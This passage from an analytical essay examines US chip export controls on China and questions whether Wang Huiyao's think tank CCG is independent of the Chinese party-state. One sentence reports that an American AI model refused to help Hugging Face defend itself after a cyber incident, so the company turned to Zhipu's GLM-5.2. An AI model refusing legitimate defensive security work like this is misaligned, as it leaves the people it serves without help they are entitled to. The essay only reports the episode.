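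Smuggling is harder to measure. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, asserts that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. American investigators had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department reportedly paused that inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in late November. If the reports are right, some of the leakage came from weak enforcement, so it is little evidence of how well strict controls would work.

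Rhodium, a research firm, also modelled how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies can use under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms would rent computing power from large American cloud companies. The stricter policy would block unlicensed renting, smuggling and H200 sales.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
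|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rented access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter, with firm enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are projections, and the figures for 2030 depend as much on Chinese factories as on American rules. They also measure computing power, not model quality, where the gap is smaller. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, refers to a frontier lead of "a few months". A developer with fewer chips can still build a strong model by using them efficiently and learning from published research, but it will have less capacity to run experiments and serve customers.

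Supporters can fairly say that the controls have slowed China down. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, writing from Froman's own institution, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which disagrees, the industry replies that China will build its own alternatives anyway and that Washington would do better to keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia's software. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

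### Whether the controls make AI safer

Wang claimed that cutting ties makes everyone less safe. Even if export controls fully succeeded in slowing China, that would not refute him, because they could preserve an American lead while making an accident more likely. Some Chinese developers told Graylin that a company short of computing power will cut corners on testing, but developers who want more chips have an interest in making that argument. Graylin also found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, which suggests that they would use most of any extra computing power to improve their products.

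The damage to trust is a stronger point in Wang's favour. Chinese contacts told Graylin that export controls and blacklists were now their main grievance, ahead of tariffs, and that they doubted Washington would honour an agreement. Any joint safety regime would need some trust, or inspections good enough to replace it.

There is also a safety argument for the controls, which Rhodium attributes to the AI company Anthropic and to American advocates of a hard line on technology. The argument is that if the most powerful AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing its development, the United States can't risk slowing down unless China does too. Chip controls slow China without Beijing's consent. An agreement could slow both countries, but neither has accepted a limit on development or a way to verify one.

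### Dangerous enough to regulate, safe enough to share

Wang calls AI "very dangerous" and wants a world body to regulate it, but he also wants closer ties between the countries that build it. These positions can be compatible. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, and in return they may share in civilian nuclear technology. AI could work similarly, with access to chips as the reward for testing and disclosure. Trade would also make AI easier to monitor. An American cloud company can see how much computing power a Chinese customer rents, and the H200 rules already require applicants to list remote users. If Chinese developers move entirely to Huawei's systems, foreigners will lose this information.

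Loke gives an example of exchange that directly helped with safety. After a cyber incident involving OpenAI, the American company Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to defend itself because an American model had refused to help. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, so this kind of exchange did not require the United States to sell chips to China.

The case against Wang is about timing. The AI WTO does not exist, and he has not said that freer trade in technology should wait for it. A chip stays useful for years after it is sold, even if the buyer later refuses to sign an agreement, and a seller who has already delivered has little left to bargain with. The same problem arose with nuclear technology in the 1950s, when Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes before there was a treaty or a system of thorough inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in the bomb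 it tested in 1974. The supplier countries responded by forming a group to control nuclear exports. They still restrict uranium enrichment equipment, even to countries that accept inspections, which is close to the selective decoupling that Froman proposed.

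## Is he an independent voice? Western analysts and Chinese critics

Foreigners who listen to Wang need to know whether they are hearing his own opinions, his government's, or a mixture of the two. His statements on AI can't settle the question because they are so close to Beijing's position. His Western critics have therefore focused on the posts he has held and how openly he has described them. Nationalists in China, by contrast, attack him because they think he is too friendly to foreigners.

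### His posts in the United Front system

The United Front Work Department is the main agency in a network that cultivates people outside the Communist Party. In *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, Australian researcher Alex Joske (2023) told a commission advising the US Congress that the targets include intellectuals, private business people, religious figures and Chinese people abroad. The work is both open and covert, and Joske said intelligence officers had posed as department officials. He did not mention Wang or CCG.

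Wang has held several posts in this system. He has sat on the central committee of the Jiusan Society, one of eight small parties that the Communist Party permits under its leadership. He was a standing director of the China Overseas Friendship Association, which Joske says the department "leads and staffs". He was also vice-chairman of the Western Returned Scholars Association, a department-supervised body for Chinese people who have studied abroad. According to a report by the same US commission, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, he has also directed that association's expert committee and served as an adviser to the Beijing committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, through which the Party consults people outside it.

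These posts are hard to interpret. The department exists to cultivate people like Wang, a scholar with foreign degrees who started a private think tank in Beijing, so his membership partly shows that the Party wanted him on its side. But a vice-chairman or director is more than a target of that effort, and Wang held several of these positions.

He was also an adviser to the department itself. According to Axios' *Semafor's China problem* (2023), Wang listed this post in his Chinese-language biography on CCG's website but not in the English one, then deleted it after *Foreign Policy* reported it in 2018. Unnamed sources told Axios that he had denied the affiliation to some American contacts. He evidently thought the post would impress Chinese readers, but leaving it out of the English biography probably hurt his credibility more than holding it did.

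Joske had set out the wider argument in a June 2020 report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. *The party speaks for you* (2020), an article on ASPI's site The Strategist, explains that the Party co-opts groups and then claims the right to speak on their behalf. Fox News later quoted ASPI as calling the creation of CCG one of the "most successful activities" of the returned scholars' association. The association also runs the official club for members of the Thousand Talents Plan, a state programme that recruits scientists from abroad.

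Joske called Wang an important figure in China's strategy for recruiting talent. Wang is unlikely to dispute that, since migration and talent are his main academic subjects. CCG also serves as a research base on talent for a group under the Party's Central Committee, so whatever CCG's legal status, it has advised the Party on at least one policy.

### The Wilson Center panel

In May 2018 the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, invited Wang to join a panel on Chinese influence operations in the United States. Marco Rubio, then a senator and since 2025 Secretary of State, wrote to the centre asking it to disclose Wang's links to the United Front Work Department. Wang did not take part.

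CCG replied that the *Foreign Policy* article "does not accurately reflect how nonprofits work in China". It has also said that Wang only advised the returned scholars' council and was never its employee. But CCG's statement at the time called him the association's vice-chairman, and even an unpaid post can carry obligations.

Jonas Parello-Plesner, in *The Curious Case of Mr. Wang and the United Front*, pointed out that Wang's own website listed his post at the Friendship Association, while the panel's announcement gave only his CCG title. The organisers could easily have found the Friendship Association post. Parello-Plesner regretted Wang's withdrawal because he would have liked to hear him speak with his affiliations disclosed.

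Wang defended CCG's independence by citing its place in the University of Pennsylvania's ranking of think tanks. Parello-Plesner answered that the same ranking included an institute that belongs to China's Ministry of State Security. The ranking is therefore not evidence of independence, but Parello-Plesner offered no example of an official telling CCG what to say.

Wang still had access to Washington institutions after the affair. On the same trip he visited the Council on Foreign Relations, the Heritage Foundation and the Asia Society. The Hudson Institute, which carried Parello-Plesner's article on its website, hosted him at an event on trade that September, and he was back at the Wilson Center in 2019.

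### Semafor, and the question of who founded CCG

The argument resumed in March 2023, when Semafor, an American news start-up, announced a series of events on US–China business. Its Chinese partners were CCG and an association affiliated with the foreign ministry, and Wang joined the project's board. Semafor's chief executive, Justin Smith, said the company had full editorial control and that neither its Chinese partners nor the Chinese government would contribute money. He added that he was under no illusion that local groups "operate independently of the Chinese Communist Party".

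Semafor was going to pay CCG to obtain official approvals and invite the Chinese speakers, so CCG was not buying favourable coverage. But a think tank that earns money by getting approvals has to stay on good terms with the officials who grant them.

Axios asked CCG about an October 2015 statement on the think tank's website that a committee of the returned scholars' association had helped to initiate it. A spokesperson answered that staff had "incorrectly" described CCG's origins, and that two individuals had founded it. Within a month, CCG published a fuller reply, "Facts about CCG", which denied that the association had founded, run or financed the think tank. CCG said that private think tanks had trouble surviving under Chinese rules, so staff had claimed a link to a respected body more than a century old.

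The explanation is plausible, given how those rules work. It also means CCG claimed a Party-linked founder when this helped at home and disowned it when it became a liability abroad. Readers need evidence from outside CCG to know which account is true.

CCG says it is funded by donations and grants from private Chinese companies and multinationals, without government money. Neither Axios nor Parello-Plesner offers evidence to the contrary. Shruti Jargad (2025), in *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, a study published in New Delhi, notes that even privately funded Chinese think tanks try to win research projects from central or local government. Private donors in China also depend on official goodwill, so their money doesn't guarantee that a think tank can say what it likes.

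### How much room a private think tank has

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute, examined CCG in May 2024 as one of four case studies in *Whispering advice, roaring praises*. The report classes CCG as "private, without official governmental affiliation", which CCG's defenders can fairly quote. But it lists CCG's first main task as promoting Beijing's official narratives abroad, and another as testing foreign reactions to policy ideas without committing the government.

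MERICS is more cautious, describing CCG's links to the United Front Work Department as "possible" and "unclear", though it notes that Wang remained on the returned scholars' council until 2021, 13 years after he founded CCG. It concludes that CCG is probably closer to the party-state than CCG admits, but still useful for opening channels.

The legal rules matter at least as much as Wang's posts. Since 2017, private think tanks have had to register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and have a sponsor, which can be a government unit or a social science federation. The sponsor reviews the think tank's political work, staffing, seminars and foreign exchanges, and if it withdraws, the think tank can lose its registration. In 2019 the authorities closed the Unirule Institute of Economics, a well-known private think tank that favoured market reforms. Jargad reports that they called it "unregistered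 and unauthorised".

Wu (2025), in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, uses the term "guided autonomy" for China's foreign-policy think tanks generally. In his view, they have little political freedom but supply background on foreign countries and specific recommendations. CCG would therefore face political limits even if Wang had never held a United Front post.

Jargad visited CCG in November 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. She rates it highly as an organiser of meetings but says that non-governmental think tanks lack direct access to government. She found that CCG's discussions are fairly open and that its staff compile the views they hear into reports for higher authorities. Officials may therefore read what a foreign guest says at a CCG lunch, which some guests will want.

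She also credits CCG with a small success, persuading officials in 2017 to call the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, an "initiative" rather than a "strategy". The date can't be right, because the government had already made "initiative" the official English term in September 2015. CCG may have argued for the change earlier, but the story is weak evidence of influence.

CCG's staff have official backgrounds as well. Zichen Wang, its deputy secretary-general since December 2025, worked for the state news agency Xinhua for more than 11 years. He founded Pekingnology, the newsletter that published the transcript of CCG's 2025 Munich lunch. He also has a master's degree from Princeton, and a former employer is poor evidence of anyone's current views.

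When a Chinese scholar departs from the official line, MERICS suggests, he may be brave, officials may tolerate his dissent because it is useful to them, or they may have arranged it. MERICS adds that statements aimed at foreigners are more likely to be arranged. This caution is sensible, but it makes it almost impossible for someone like Wang to prove his independence, since both agreeing and disagreeing with Beijing can count as messaging. A better test is whether he has taken positions that harmed him at home.

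### Attacks on him inside China

In 2020 the Ministry of Justice published draft rules on permanent residence for foreigners. Wang had argued for years that China should make it easier for them to stay, and nationalists called him a traitor online. He faced similar attacks in October 2025, when CCG praised a new visa for young science and technology graduates from abroad.

Both times, Wang was defending his government's policy. The abuse shows that he will support an unpopular idea in public, and his long interest in migration suggests that he believes in it. But a spokesman who only repeated official policy would have attracted the same abuse, so it is weak evidence of whether he is independent of the state.

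An event that CCG held in 2021 is better evidence. Chinese scholars there spoke bluntly about the country's poor image abroad, and one complaint was that the Party's propaganda for foreigners simply copied its propaganda at home. Online critics then attacked CCG and the speakers, and posts about the event began to disappear.

Even so, the criticism stayed within limits. Xi told the Politburo in May 2021 that China should present a "credible, lovable and respectable" image, so the scholars were attacking how officials pursued a goal that Xi shared. CCG also survived, unlike Unirule. MERICS reports that at another frank CCG discussion in October 2023, scholars complained about the approvals they needed for foreign travel and said that official talking points made it harder to persuade foreigners.

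CCG can evidently host arguments about how China should deal with the outside world. None of these episodes involved Wang opposing a decision the leadership had already made, and it would be risky for him to try. He has had little reason to do so on AI, since he largely agrees with Beijing.

### How useful he is as a contact on AI

A contact in Track II dialogue does not have to be independent. An American who wants to know what Beijing would accept may learn more from someone close to the relevant officials, as long as that connection is public.

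The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue of this kind on AI and national security since 2019, and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, helped start it on the Chinese side, and Tsinghua is a state university, so American participants are unlikely to think the Chinese group is independent of the government.

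Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue return repeatedly to one subject, so they can do slow technical work such as compiling a shared glossary of AI terms. Two governments can't agree to limit a system if they define it differently. This kind of work isn't possible at CCG's Munich lunches, which are on the record and seldom touch on AI.

AI specialists can also get closer to China's leaders. Jargad notes that scholars brief the Politburo at its study sessions, including on AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the April 2025 session on AI. CCG can send reports to the leadership, but it has no comparable expertise.

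Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, said in February 2026 that there was no trust between the two countries on AI. Their governments have since opened talks, but rivals can talk without trusting each other, and an emergency line is most useful to countries that don't trust each other. Personal ties among editors, executives and former ministers may make such talks easier to defend politically, but neither side can learn from those ties what the other's laboratories have built or how they have tested it.

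No one appears to have published an assessment of Wang's own part in AI diplomacy. MERICS's profile of CCG does not mention the subject, and the disputes of 2018 and 2023 were about influence operations and a media partnership. The best argument that he could be useful is that the official talks of September 2026 ran through the trade channel. Wang's closest contacts are trade officials and business leaders, and he could help AI specialists reach them, but there is no public sign that either government has asked him to.
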